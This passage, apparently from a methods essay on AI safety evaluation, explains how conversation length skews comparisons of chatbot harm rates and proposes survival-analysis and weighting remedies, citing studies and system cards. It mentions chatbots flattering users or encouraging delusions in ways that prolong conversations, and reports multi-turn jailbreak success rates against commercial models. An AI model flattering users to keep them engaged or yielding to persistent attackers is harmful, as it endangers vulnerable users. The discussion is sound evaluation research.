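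The simple share of patients with a given side effect is often a reasonable estimate of risk, but it can be badly wrong. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues, 2024) summarises an analysis of 186 types of side effect in 17 trials. Compared with a method that accounts for both unequal follow-up and competing events, the simple share was off by less than 5% on average, but it understated the risk by up to a factor of three. It remains the usual way to report side effects, although all six guidelines that Rufibach and colleagues reviewed acknowledge that follow-up times vary.

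The analogy with drug trials fails in several ways. Trials usually assign patients to treatments at random, whereas people choose their chatbots. A patient who leaves a trial may also have a later side effect that nobody records. When a user ends a chat after five turns, that chat has no further replies to record. Data are missing only if the evaluator cuts the conversation short or wants to know what happens to the user afterwards.

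Harm can also affect how long exposure lasts. People often stop taking a drug that makes them ill. *Important Considerations for Signal Detection and Evaluation* points out that this leaves the other group with more time in which to record side effects. A chatbot that flatters a user or encourages a delusion may have the opposite effect and keep that person talking. A long conversation is therefore not good evidence that a chatbot is safe, even though long treatment in a drug trial is often a sign that patients tolerate the drug.

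## Running safety tests in which every model gets the same number of turns

Users and models determine how long recorded conversations last. In a test, the evaluator controls the length, so testing is the most direct way to compare models at equal length. But even when every model has the same turn limit, other design choices can give one model more chances to cause harm than another.

### How many turns to run

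If every conversation runs for 50 turns and the judge labels every reply, the evaluator also has results for the first 1, 5 and 20 turns. A short test alone can miss differences between models that appear late, as it would have with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 on delusions.

The main argument against long tests is cost. A chat model processes the whole conversation again before each reply, so the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. If all messages are equally long, a 50-turn conversation needs about 6 times as much input as a 20-turn one and 100 times as much as a 5-turn one. The cost can still be modest. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. It recommends 200 conversations of up to 30 turns and estimates that testing one provider costs about $220.

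Very long tests can also fail to distinguish between models. If one model has a 10% risk of a harmful reply at every turn and another has a 20% risk, 41% of the first model's conversations and 67% of the second's contain harm after five turns. After 30 turns the figures are 96% and 99.9%, so both models look unsafe. A simulated user that knows it has 50 turns may also escalate more slowly, which would make the first five turns milder than a real five-turn test.

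### What ends a conversation

Many tests set a maximum length but let conversations end earlier, which can create a strong false signal. In Ozmen and Majumdar's data, the automated user stopped when an attempt succeeded or after eight turns, so every failed attempt lasted exactly eight turns, while successful ones averaged 3.3. A classifier could separate the two groups almost entirely by length, because any attempt shorter than eight turns had succeeded.

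Cutting all conversations to six turns lowered the classifiers' AUROC from 0.991 to between 0.65 and 0.70. Ozmen and Majumdar calculate that length accounted for about 95% of the original separation between the two groups. Their calculation assumes that the length-related and other features were normally distributed and independent of each other within each group.

Cutting every conversation to six turns made the lengths equal but excluded the shorter conversations, leaving 2,926 of 7,525. The published percentages imply that only about 640 of the roughly 5,240 successful attempts remained, but almost all of the roughly 2,290 failures did. In the second test, the classifiers therefore had to tell failures from unusually slow successes, which is probably harder, so the fall in AUROC does not measure the effect of length alone.

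Comparing models on the shortened conversations would be a worse mistake. The cut removed most of the cases in which a model gave in quickly, which lowered the success rate from 69.6% to 21.9%. To equalize length, evaluators have to run the conversations to the same point rather than discard those that ended early.

A transcript can show fewer turns than the model took. After a refusal, the automated user could delete the exchange and try again, up to twice per attempt, and the transcripts omit the deleted exchanges. An eight-turn transcript may therefore represent ten replies. Because the deleted replies were refusals, a per-turn compliance rate calculated from the transcripts would be too high.

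Other stopping rules favour particular models. If a test ends at the first refusal, a model that refuses at once gets only one turn, and evaluators don't learn whether it would have given in on the fourth. If the simulated user may leave, a dull or unhelpful model can get fewer turns than an engaging one. A fixed number of turns avoids both problems, but some conversations will continue after a real person would have left.

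### Scripted and live users

A scripted user sends every model the same messages, so differences between their replies come from the models or from chance. But a fixed message may not fit the reply before it. Suppose the third message thanks the model for recommending a dose. If the model refused to recommend one, the message makes no sense, and the model may respond to the confusion instead of the risk. Belli and colleagues rejected scripts for this reason. They also decided against having people pretend to be in crisis, because of the ethical questions and the cost.

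Some tests fix the model's side of the history too. In its system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI describes tests that typically consist of very long conversations in which earlier models have already behaved badly. Every new model continues from the same history, so the length is the same for all of them. This tests whether a model can recover from a bad start, but not how often it would have reached that point by itself. A model that would never have encouraged a delusion at turn 3 still has to answer at turn 30 as if it had.

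A live simulated user reacts to each reply, so it can find failures that a scriptwriter did not foresee, but it also sends different messages to different models. It might reveal suicidal thoughts at turn 2 to a sympathetic chatbot and at turn 8 to a curt one. In a ten-turn test, the first chatbot then has nine chances to mishandle the disclosure and the second has three, although both conversations are equally long.

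Simulated users do not always disclose what their instructions call for. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians reviewed VERA-MH's simulated users and found them mostly realistic overall and somewhat realistic in how they wrote. The users' level of suicide risk usually matched the instructions, but their openness about it matched exactly in only a minority of cases. Most mismatches were off by one category. If the mismatches differ between chatbots, chatbots given the same number of turns may still face different levels of disclosure.

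A turn can also contain nothing that tests the model's safety. The simulated users in early versions of VERA-MH thanked the chatbot profusely and exchanged a lot of pleasantries. A ten-turn conversation with three turns of thanks gives the model only seven real chances to fail. Belli and colleagues changed the instructions to make the users more realistic, which probably also gave the model more chances to fail in the same number of turns.

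The same program should play the user for every model. Salmani and Lewis had each model talk to a second copy of itself playing the user, so differences between their models could partly come from the simulated users. Even with one program, live conversations vary by chance, so each user profile needs several runs. Running scripted and live versions of the same cases is a useful check. If one model does better than another only in the live versions, its advantage probably depends on how it steers the conversation.

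### After the first harmful reply

Stopping each conversation at the first harmful reply saves money, and evaluators can still calculate cumulative risk as long as every other conversation reaches the turn limit. However, they can't see what would have happened next. One model might correct itself on the following turn while another gives ten more harmful replies, and the two would have identical records.

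If the test continues after a harmful reply, the later turns measure how the model behaves with that reply already in the conversation. In the medication test by Jamil and Schmitt, an unsafe second reply was much more common after an unsafe first one. A simulated user that has already obtained the harmful answer may also run out of things to ask, and the remaining turns then lower the per-turn rate of harmful replies without giving the evaluator any new information.

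The best solution is to continue the conversation after the first harmful reply and report two results separately. The turn of the first harmful reply gives the cumulative risk, and the share of harmful replies after that turn measures how well the model recovers. An evaluator who can't run the extra turns should report only the first result, not a conversation average.

### Weighting the lengths by real use

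Results at several lengths can disagree, and then someone has to decide how much each length matters. One approach is to weight the cumulative risk at each length by the share of real conversations that are about that long:

weighted risk = w(1) × R(1) + w(5) × R(5) + w(20) × R(20) + w(50) × R(50)

Here R(k) is the cumulative risk at turn k, and w(k) is the share of conversations whose length is closest to k turns. Suppose model G has a 0.5% risk per turn in the first ten turns and 2% per turn after that, while model H has a constant 1% per turn. Suppose also that a general assistant has 70%, 25%, 4% and 1% of its conversations at the four lengths, and a companion app has 10%, 30%, 40% and 20%.

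| Measure | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Risk by turn 1 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Risk by turn 5 | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Risk by turn 20 | 22.3% | 18.2% |
| Risk by turn 50 | 57.6% | 39.5% |
| Weighted for the general assistant | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| Weighted for the companion app | 21.2% | 16.8% |

G is safer up to about turn 15 and H is safer after that, so the better choice depends on how long a product's conversations run. A test at any single length would miss this. The comparison stays length-matched because both models' scores use the same weight for each length. Weighting each model's scores by the lengths of its own real conversations would bring the result closer to the total effect.

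Weighting cannot make up for unrealistic test conversations. It treats the first five turns of a 50-turn test like a real five-turn conversation, although a person who stays for 50 turns usually wants something different from a person who leaves after five. Weighting by subject as well as length would reduce this problem. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds that nobody knows how closely the small simulated test sets used for mental health match the language of real users. The objection is sound, although four of the paper's six authors work at Slingshot AI, a mental-health AI company that can offer its own conversations as an alternative.

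### OpenAI's simulated users

Published tests often leave out the details needed to judge these choices. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) reports tests in which simulated users hold extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The description gives no turn limit, stopping rule or average length.

OpenAI also leaves the scoring rule unclear. It writes that it checks whether any reply breaks its policies, which suggests one verdict per conversation, but then defines the score as the share of the model's messages that comply. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.913 on self-harm, which means that violations occurred in 8.7% of conversations if the score is per conversation, or in 8.7% of replies if it is per turn, as the definition suggests. At the per-turn rate, about 60% of ten-turn conversations would contain at least one violation if failures are independent.

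OpenAI's August 2026 system card, *GPT-5.6*, describes the test in nearly the same words but gives different self-harm scores for the same two models.

| Model | May card | August card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.924 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.913 | 0.839 |

The order of the models has reversed, and the failure rate of GPT-5.3 Instant has more than doubled. OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores between cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. A change in the length of the simulated conversations could have contributed too, but outsiders can't check this without published lengths.

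The August card also shows different results for simulated and real users. With simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 on self-harm, significantly below the 0.967 of the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no matching increase in bad replies when it tried the new model with real users, and plans to investigate the discrepancy. The simulated cases were deliberately difficult, which may fully explain it. Real conversations may also have been too short for the problem to appear. Breaking down the simulated results by turn would help test this.

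### VERA-MH

Belli and colleagues are much more open about the design of VERA-MH. They state the turn limit, list it among the choices that influence the score, and publish their code. However, they let the simulated user leave when it expects nothing more useful from the chatbot, and many users left in apparent frustration. The chatbots therefore did not all get the same number of turns.

In the published totals, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 2,063 replies and GPT-4o produced 2,597, or about 10 and 13 per conversation if both had the recommended 200 conversations. If both models had a 1% risk of harm at every turn, about 10% of Claude's conversations and 12% of GPT-4o's would contain harm. This small gap would come entirely from when the simulated users decided to leave.

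The judge rates the whole conversation on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot recognises a possible risk and whether it guides the user to human care. Longer conversations can push these ratings in opposite directions. They give the chatbot more chances to say something harmful, which can only worsen the rating, but also more chances to mention a crisis line, which it would be marked down for omitting. A single correction for length would not suit both harmful statements and omissions, so the evaluator would have to report them separately at each length.

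VERA-MH's judge also moves on to the next dimension after finding one failure. This makes the ratings more consistent, but they do not show at which turn a failure occurred or how many more followed. Rating the same transcripts turn by turn could provide the missing cumulative risks without any new conversations, at least up to the point where users began to leave.

### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

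In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared 15 commercial models for Cisco. They tested each model with 2,006 single prompts and the whole group with a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. The models ranked very differently on the two tests. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest attack success rate for single prompts but the lowest for multi-turn attacks. Gemini 3 Pro did much better than Nova 2 Lite on single prompts but far worse on multi-turn attacks.

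Some of the increase from one test to the other could come from extra tries. The last column below shows the chance of at least one success in five independent tries if each succeeds at the single-prompt rate. Five is an illustration, because Conley and Chang do not state a turn limit, a stopping rule or the number of turns per attack.

| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn attack | Expected from five tries |
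|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | 63.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% | 74.6% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | 87.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% | 87.6% |

Five tries would explain nearly all of the increase for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Grok without reasoning, but less than half of it for GPT-5.4. Nova 2 Lite's rate fell, even though extra tries should have raised it.

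Giving every model the same number of independent tries would keep the single-prompt order, so it cannot explain the new ranking. The two tests may have used requests of different difficulty, some models may resist persistent users better than others, or the models may have had unequal numbers of turns. Publishing the number of turns per attack for each model would let readers check the last possibility.

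It is also unclear what counts as one attack. The 6,986 attacks took place in 1,456 conversations, an average of about 4.8 per conversation. If an "attack" is a complete series of attempts, extra tries raise the rate as calculated above. If it is a single exchange, the multi-turn figure is closer to a per-turn rate, and the share of conversations with at least one success would be higher.

Conley and Chang recommend a manual review of any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, as they did for eight of the 15 models. If each try had a constant 5% chance of succeeding against a model, the gap would be 17.6 points after five tries, which exceeds the limit even if persistence did nothing to weaken the model. The rule would work better if it compared the multi-turn rate with the rate expected from the same number of single tries.

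Cisco sells security products for AI systems, which gives it an interest in showing that models fail under pressure. In its summary of the study, Cisco argues that companies need safeguards outside the model and notes that such findings inform its own product, Cisco AI Defense. This interest is another reason to want the missing details, though it is not evidence that the figures are wrong.

### A check for an effect of length

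Evaluators can also test whether length affected their results. Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *AttuneBench*, did this for a benchmark of emotional intelligence, which is related to safety but distinct from it. They recorded 200 conversations between 11 people and eight chatbots, then scored 11 other models on them. At each turn, the tested model drafted a reply and predicted the person's feelings and preferences, and then the recorded conversation continued unchanged. Every model therefore had the same turns.

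The conversations lasted from 5 to 11 turns. Lubrano and colleagues compared the 162 that had at most six turns with the 38 longer ones and found no significant difference in any model's overall score after correcting for multiple comparisons. They acknowledge that 38 conversations are too few to detect a modest effect.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.18 points lower on short conversations than on long ones, while Mistral Large scored 1.30 points higher on short ones. The difference between their scores therefore changed by about 2.5 points with conversation length, which is large given that the best and worst of the 11 models are only 4.2 points apart. The change may be due to chance, but we cannot rule out from these data that length affects the ranking.

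The result also does not apply to worst-case scores or to long conversations. The overall score is built from averages, which need not change with length, and no conversation went beyond 11 turns. Within conversations, the models' accuracy at judging how the chatbot had behaved fell slightly, from 86.6% in the first third to 83.2% in the last. People also had to annotate every turn and often preferred to keep conversations short, so the lengths partly reflect the workload.

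### A protocol for equal exposure

A test can avoid most of these problems by following every conversation to the same turn and publishing cumulative risk at several points along the way. There is a precedent in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which plots how often the model avoids giving unsafe help in all of n attacks, for different values of n. Separate attacks are a different estimand from the turns of one conversation, but the same kind of curve works for both. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

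1. Choose the user profiles and the definition of harm before testing. Use the same profiles, the same program as the user and the same number of runs for every model.
2. Run every conversation for 50 turns without telling the simulated user the limit. After each turn, have the user note outside the transcript whether it would leave now, but continue anyway. These notes give a rough idea of how long each model would hold its users.
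3. Count every reply the model produces, including any that the software deletes and retries. If a model ends the chat itself, treat the remaining turns as free of harm and report how often this happened.
4. Label each reply and record the turn of the first harmful one. Publish the share of conversations with a harmful reply by turns 1, 5, 20 and 50.
5. Report separately how many of the replies after the first harmful one were also harmful.
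6. Repeat some of the cases with scripted users, and state whether the ranking of the models changes.
7. If a single number is necessary, publish the weights behind it and the source of the weights, so that readers with a different product can substitute their own.

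## Comparing recorded conversations of unequal length

An evaluator who works from logs cannot make every conversation run for 50 turns, because the users have already decided when to stop. Several methods still allow a comparison at equal length, but they require a label from the judge for every turn, rather than one per conversation, and a record of why each conversation ended.

A log can end before the user leaves. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) analyses how long 36 students kept using ChatGPT, based on histories they donated. Each history stops at the donation date, so a student who continued afterwards looks the same as one who had stopped. Replies are missing when an export date cuts a conversation short, but when the user leaves, they count as missing only if the analyst wants the direct effect at equal conversation lengths. Young and colleagues therefore define censoring,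 or failing to observe an outcome, relative to the estimand, the quantity being estimated.

### Scoring only the first turns

The simplest method is to choose a number of turns k and find the share of conversations with a harmful reply in the first k turns. In the running example, model A has a 2% risk per turn and 5-turn conversations, and model B has a 1% risk per turn and 20-turn conversations. With k = 5, the result is 9.6% for A and 4.9% for B. This requires no assumption about people who left early, because every conversation in the example reaches turn 5.

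Real logs contain many conversations shorter than k turns. If the evaluator keeps them and counts those without a harmful reply as harmless, the result is the risk within the first k turns as people use the model in practice. Dropping them leaves conversations of equal length but can badly distort the result. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 conversations get a harmful reply at turn 2, and that 60 of those 100 users leave at once. The other 940 conversations continue to turn 5 without further harm. The risk within five turns is 10%, but dropping the 60 short conversations lowers the estimate to 4.3% (40 of 940).

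Coppock (2019) describes the same mistake in experiments that measure how people answer emails. In one of them, election officials replied to 70.5% of questions from senders with non-Latino white names and 64.8% of questions from senders with Latino names. The researchers then compared how friendly the replies were. But some officials may have replied only to senders with non-Latino white names. The two sets of replies would then come from different kinds of officials, and could differ in friendliness even if no official used a different tone for the two groups.

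Scoring only the first k turns also misses later harm. Evaluators can report scores for several values of k, but only up to the turn by which all of one model's conversations have ended.

### Survival curves

A survival curve also uses the conversations that ended early, but only for the turns they contain. For each turn, the evaluator calculates the hazard from the conversations that reached that turn without a harmful reply, then combines the hazards into a cumulative risk as before.

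The result is called the Kaplan–Meier estimate. When a user leaves, the evaluator excludes them from the calculation for all later turns, counting them as neither harmed nor safe.

| Turn | Conversations with no harm so far | First harmful reply | Unharmed users who then left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 480 |
| 2 | 500 | 10 | 240 |
| 3 | 250 | 5 | – |

Here 35 of 1,000 conversations, or 3.5%, contain a harmful reply within three turns. The hazard is 2% at each turn, so the survival estimate is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. The 3.5% figure describes what happened to users, while the 5.9% figure estimates what would have happened if everyone had stayed for three turns. That estimate is correct only if those who left would have faced the same 2% risk as those who stayed.

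Published survival curves for language models mostly avoid this problem. *SaFeR-Steer* plots the time until a reply first scores below 2 on a safety scale from −3 to 3, and the dialogues without such a reply all stop at turn 10. In the marshmallow test by Bogdanov and colleagues, agents that kept waiting all stopped at step 20. The researchers chose these limits in advance, so the cutoff does not depend on an individual run's risk. In logs, each user chooses when to stop, and that choice may be related to the risk.

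Bogdanov and colleagues also report the area under the survival curve, which is the average number of steps before a failure, up to the limit of 20. It was 16.47. An evaluator could report the average number of harm-free turns in the same way, which avoids choosing one turn for the comparison.

### When departure is informative

Departure is informative when people who leave would have faced a different risk from those who stay, even after accounting for what the evaluator knows about them. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* gives the example of patients who leave a study because they respond poorly to a drug and move to another hospital. They are more likely to stop taking the drug than patients who remain in the study.

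The error can go in either direction. Suppose half of a model's users bring an easy topic with no risk, and half bring a hard topic with a 2% chance of a harmful reply at every turn. If everyone stayed for 20 turns, 16.6% of all users would get a harmful reply. Now suppose one of the groups leaves after turn 5.

| Who leaves after turn 5 | Survival estimate at turn 20 | Risk if everyone had stayed |
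|---|---|---|
| Users with the easy topic | 29.7% | 16.6% |
| Users with the hard topic | 4.8% | 16.6% |

Kireyev found that people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner, which would make a survival curve too optimistic. Distressed users may stay longer, which would make it too pessimistic. If one model attracts the first group and another the second, the comparison between them is off by the sum of both errors.

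A curve that fits the data well is no evidence that competing causes are independent. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, studied animals that can die of several causes, where a death from one cause hides when another would have killed the animal. Tsiatis proved that any observed pattern of deaths is compatible with independent causes, and also with infinitely many kinds of dependence. In an example with two dependent causes and one set of values, 37% of the animals would survive to age 10 if only the first cause existed, but the usual calculation, which assumes independence, gives 14%.

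An evaluator therefore cannot tell from the recorded turns of a chat alone whether departure was informative, but can still look for warning signs. The dermatology guide recommends finding out what predicts loss to follow-up, then checking whether the same factors predict the outcome. With chatbots, obvious factors to check are the topic of the first message and whether the chatbot refused a request.

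### Weighting by the probability of staying

If the log contains the reasons people leave, weighting can correct for informative departure. The evaluator first estimates the probability that a user with a given history will continue after each turn. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of staying until turn t. Each conversation that reaches turn t gets a weight of 1 divided by that chance, so that it also represents similar conversations that ended earlier. The evaluator then calculates the survival curve from the weighted counts.

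*Informative Censoring* illustrates the arithmetic of weighting with 100 hospital patients with COVID-19, of whom 80 go home before day 30. The 20 who remain each get a weight of 5, which restores the original 100. Weighting corrects the estimated death rate only when different kinds of patients get different weights, because a weight of 5 for everybody multiplies the deaths and the patients equally and leaves the rate unchanged.

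Suppose 1,000 conversations pass turn 5 without a harmful reply, half on a hard topic and half on an easy one. Of the users with the hard topic, 80% continue, and 5% of those who continue get a harmful reply at turn 6. Of the users with the easy topic, 20% continue, and 1% of those who continue get a harmful reply at turn 6.

| Topic | Reached turn 6 | Harmful replies | Weight | Weighted conversations | Weighted harmful replies |
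|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 400 | 20 | 1.25 | 500 | 25 |
| Easy | 100 | 1 | 5 | 500 | 5 |
| Total | 500 | 21 | | 1,000 | 30 |

The hazard at turn 6 is 21 in 500, or 4.2%, without weights and 3.0% with them. The weighted figure is the hazard the evaluator would have seen if all 1,000 users had continued.

The example also shows how the method tends to fail. One harmful reply on the easy topic counts as five, so if chance had produced two instead of one, the estimate would have been 3.5%. *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* warns of wide confidence intervals even when the method's assumptions hold. The problem gets worse with long conversations, because the chance of staying for 50 turns may be tiny and the weights therefore huge. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* recommends "stabilised"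 weights, which replace the 1 in the numerator with a simpler estimate of the probability of staying. These weights vary less, which makes the result more precise.

Weighting also fails if people leave for reasons that the log doesn't contain. Young and colleagues point out that many trials record patients' characteristics only at the start, so researchers have to assume that no later change affected both departure and outcome, which is often implausible. Chat logs are better because they contain every message up to the departure, but they don't show whether a user was drunk, had a friend in the room, or switched to another chatbot.

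Every user in a group may leave, and then there is no one left in that group to weight. If every user with an easy topic leaves by turn 5, no weight can make the remaining users, who have hard topics, represent them. Young and colleagues use "positivity" for the requirement that some people of every kind remain. Model A's conversations violate it completely after turn 5.

### Putting bounds on the answer

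An evaluator who does not trust any assumption about the users who left can still calculate the lowest and highest risk that the data allow. The lowest assumes that none of those users would have been harmed by turn k, and the highest assumes that all of them would have been. In the survival table above, 35 conversations contained harm and 720 users left unharmed before turn 3, so the risk by turn 3 if everyone had stayed lies between 3.5% and 75.5%.

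We can rarely rank two models using a range this wide. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) describes such bounds as wide and uninformative unless the researcher adds restrictions. The prostate cancer trial that Young and colleagues analyse has the same problem. Of the 125 patients on high-dose oestrogen, 26 died of prostate cancer and 63 of other causes. Of the 127 on placebo, 35 died of prostate cancer and 54 of other causes. If nobody had died of other causes, the share dying of prostate cancer could have been anywhere from 20.8% to 71.2% with the drug and from 27.6% to 70.1% with the placebo, even if we ignore any patients lost to follow-up.

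The range narrows considerably under a moderate assumption, such as that users who left would have faced between half and twice the hazard of those who stayed. In the survival table, their hazard would then be between 1% and 4% per turn instead of 2%, which puts the risk by turn 3 between 4.7% and 8.2%. If another model's range lies entirely above or below this one, the ranking holds under every assumption within these bounds. The factor of two is a judgement, and readers who disagree with it can substitute their own.

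*Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom, 2025) bounds the effect of a characteristic on the time to an event, without assuming how that time relates to when people leave the study. The method combines the bounds from people with different characteristics, and the paper provides software in R. In a comparison of AI models using chat logs, the characteristic of interest would be the AI model, and the others could include the topic and the user's history. The method still requires a statistical model of how these characteristics affect the time to the first harmful reply.

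### Applying each model's hazards to the same lengths

Standardisation estimates how often each model's conversations would contain harm if both models had the same mix of lengths. The evaluator uses each model's hazards to estimate its cumulative risk at each length, then averages these risks with the same weights for both models, as with test results.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative risk at turn 5 | 9.6% | 4.9% |
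| Cumulative risk at turn 20 | 33.2% | 18.2% |
| Half of conversations at each length | 21.4% | 11.6% |

A looks almost twice as risky as B at the common mix of lengths, but none of A's conversations went past turn 5. The figure of 33.2% therefore assumes that A's hazard would have stayed at 2% for another 15 turns. The log contains no evidence for or against this assumption. Without the assumption, we can say only that A's risk by turn 20 is between 9.6% and 100%.

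The evaluator can calculate how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the ranking. A would match B's 18.2% at turn 20 only if its hazard fell from 2% to about 0.66% after turn 5, roughly a threefold drop. Whether that is plausible depends on the product, and the report of the comparison should at least give the hazard at which the two models tie. The evaluator could also restrict the mix to lengths that both models reached, which here means five turns or fewer.

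When users differ as well as lengths, the evaluator can standardise both together with a regression. Bogdanov and colleagues use a suitable form, in which h is the hazard at turn t:

log(h ÷ (1 − h)) = α(t) + β × characteristics

Every turn has its own baseline α(t), so the hazard can rise or fall from one turn to the next in any pattern. To compare two models' logs, the evaluator would fit this equation separately to each model's conversations, including the topic of the first message among the characteristics. The evaluator would then use each fitted equation to predict the risk for every conversation in both logs, as if that model had handled all of them, and average the predictions to get the model's standardised risk. Young and colleagues call this a version of the g-formula, a general method for estimating what would happen under a treatment.

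A common shortcut is to assume that a characteristic multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every turn. Li and colleagues tested this assumption in their study of models that users pressed to change correct answers, and found that it failed for several measures of how much the conversation's content had shifted. Estimating each model's hazards separately avoids assuming that the ratio between models is constant. The problem of informative departure remains, because the hazards at late turns still come only from people who stayed.

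### Regression with turns as exposure

Another option is to model the number of harmful replies instead of the time until the first one. A Poisson regression, the standard choice for counts, can include the number of turns as exposure:

log(expected harmful replies) = log(turns) + b₀ + b₁ × (1 for model B, 0 for model A)

Raising e to the power b₁ gives the ratio of the two per-turn rates, which is 0.5 in the running example. The method uses every reply, including those after the first harmful one. The evaluator can also easily add the topic or the type of user to the equation.

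It assumes that the rate per turn is constant. *Model-Assisted Causal Inference for the Treatment Effect on Recurrent Events* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when the rate changes. The paper studies bleeding in patients with heart pumps, who can bleed several times and may die during the study. In a simulated trial, the rate of events started at two a year and rose by about 65% every 1.2 years. A treatment that halved the death rate but had no effect on events still substantially changed the number of events per year of life. Treated patients lived longer, so more of their time fell in the later years, when the rate was higher.

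Chatbots may also show more concerning behaviour later in a conversation. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that scores for concerning behaviour increased with the turn number, though their simulated users were steering the chatbots towards a failure. An evaluator can allow for a changing rate by using one row of data per turn and adding the turn number to the equation. This compares the models' replies at the same point in the conversation.

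A second assumption is that a conversation's length is unrelated to its rate of harm. Statisticians call such a relationship "informative cluster size"; here, each conversation is a cluster of turns. *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* (Seaman, Pavlou and Copas, 2014) notes that standard regression models for grouped data generally assume there is no such relationship. If harm makes people stay, harmful conversations gain extra harmless turns, which lowers the AI model's rate of harm per turn.

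Reporting the two parts of the rate separately makes this easier to spot. In *Doubly robust estimation of while-alive estimands in individually-randomized and cluster-randomized trials*, Fang, Zhao and Li (2026) study medical events per unit of time alive and suggest reporting the average number of events and the average survival time alongside the ratio. For chatbots, these would be the average numbers of harmful replies and turns per conversation.

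### Why matching on final length misleads

Comparing only conversations of equal length, such as 5-turn with 5-turn and 20-turn with 20-turn, gives misleading results when harm affects how long people stay in a conversation.

Two new hypothetical models, also called C and D, each give a harmful reply to half of their users at turn 1 and none afterwards. C's harmed users stay for 20 turns, perhaps to argue, and its unharmed users leave after 5. With D, 90% of conversations last 5 turns and 10% last 20, whether or not the first reply was harmful.

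| Final length | Harm in C's conversations | Harm in D's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 turns | 0% | 50% |
| 20 turns | 100% | 50% |

Weighting both models to D's lengths gives C a score of 10% (90% × 0% + 10% × 100%) and D a score of 50%. C appears five times safer, although the two models harm the same share of users. If the evaluator instead weights them to C's lengths, which are half and half, both get 50%, which is right only by luck. The evaluator could give C any score from 0% to 100% by changing the mix of lengths.

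The other methods treat the pair differently:

| Method | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Harm within the first 5 turns | 50% | 50% |
| Survival curve at turn 20 | 50% | 50% |
| Turn-by-turn hazards applied to D's lengths | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful replies per turn | 4.0% | 7.7% |
| Matching on final length, with D's lengths | 10% | 50% |

The survival curve and the hazards work here because they include every conversation that reached a given turn, regardless of when it later ended. The hazard at turn 1 is 50% for both models. Matching on final length fails because it groups conversations by something that happened after the harm. Count regression also fails, because C's harmed users each add 19 harmless turns.

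Sorting subjects by a variable that the treatment affects is a well-known error in experiments. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) find in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that social scientists often distort results this way, for example by adding such variables to a regression as controls. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), comparing people with the same value of such a variable generally has no causal meaning unless the treatment leaves that variable unchanged. *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects* gives a medical example in which an aggressive treatment prevents some cases of kidney failure but has no effect on anyone's risk of a heart attack. Among patients who develop kidney failure, the heart attack rates of the two treatment groups still differ by 6 percentage points, because the treatment changed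 which patients developed kidney failure.

Similar selection occurs in tests of chatbots. Li and colleagues kept only conversations in which the model's first answer was correct, so their nine models faced different subsets of the 700 questions. A weak model's subset probably contained fewer hard questions. Jamil and Schmitt measure how often a model gives unsafe medication advice after first giving a safe reply, which leaves out scenarios where the first reply was unsafe. They report the number of eligible conversations for each model, which shows how unequal the groups are. These measures are useful for studying a single model, but when they are used to rank models, they can make one that fails early look better than it is.

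An evaluator can avoid this problem by matching on information from before the conversation, such as the topic of the first message or how long the person's chats usually were before they tried either model.

### What random assignment fixes

A company that runs two models can assign users to them at random. Apart from chance differences, the two groups then have the same mix of topics, moods and intended lengths. If the logs are complete, the difference between the two groups' shares of conversations with harm by turn k is the total effect of the model. Young and colleagues show that this comparison needs no weighting and no assumption about why people leave.

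But users still decide when to stop after they have started talking to the model. Matching on final length would therefore be just as wrong for C and D if users had been randomly assigned to them. The direct effect also remains uncertain, because when users stopped was not randomized.

*Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* (Janvin, Young and colleagues, 2023) discusses a large trial of blood pressure treatment in which patients on intensive treatment had more episodes of acute kidney injury than those on standard treatment, but fewer of them died. Because treatment was randomly assigned, both differences are real effects of the treatment. However, the extra episodes might have occurred only because more patients were alive to have them. Similarly, if a model's users get more harmful replies and also stay longer, the extra harmful replies might have occurred only because the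 conversations were longer.

Comparing hazards doesn't solve the problem of unequal length, because randomisation is lost over time, as *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* describes. Suppose that 10% of users are vulnerable, the rest face no risk, and nobody leaves the conversation early. At every turn, one model has a 20% chance of harming a vulnerable user and another has a 10% chance.

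| | Riskier model | Safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard at turn 1 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Hazard at turn 10 | 0.29% | 0.41% |
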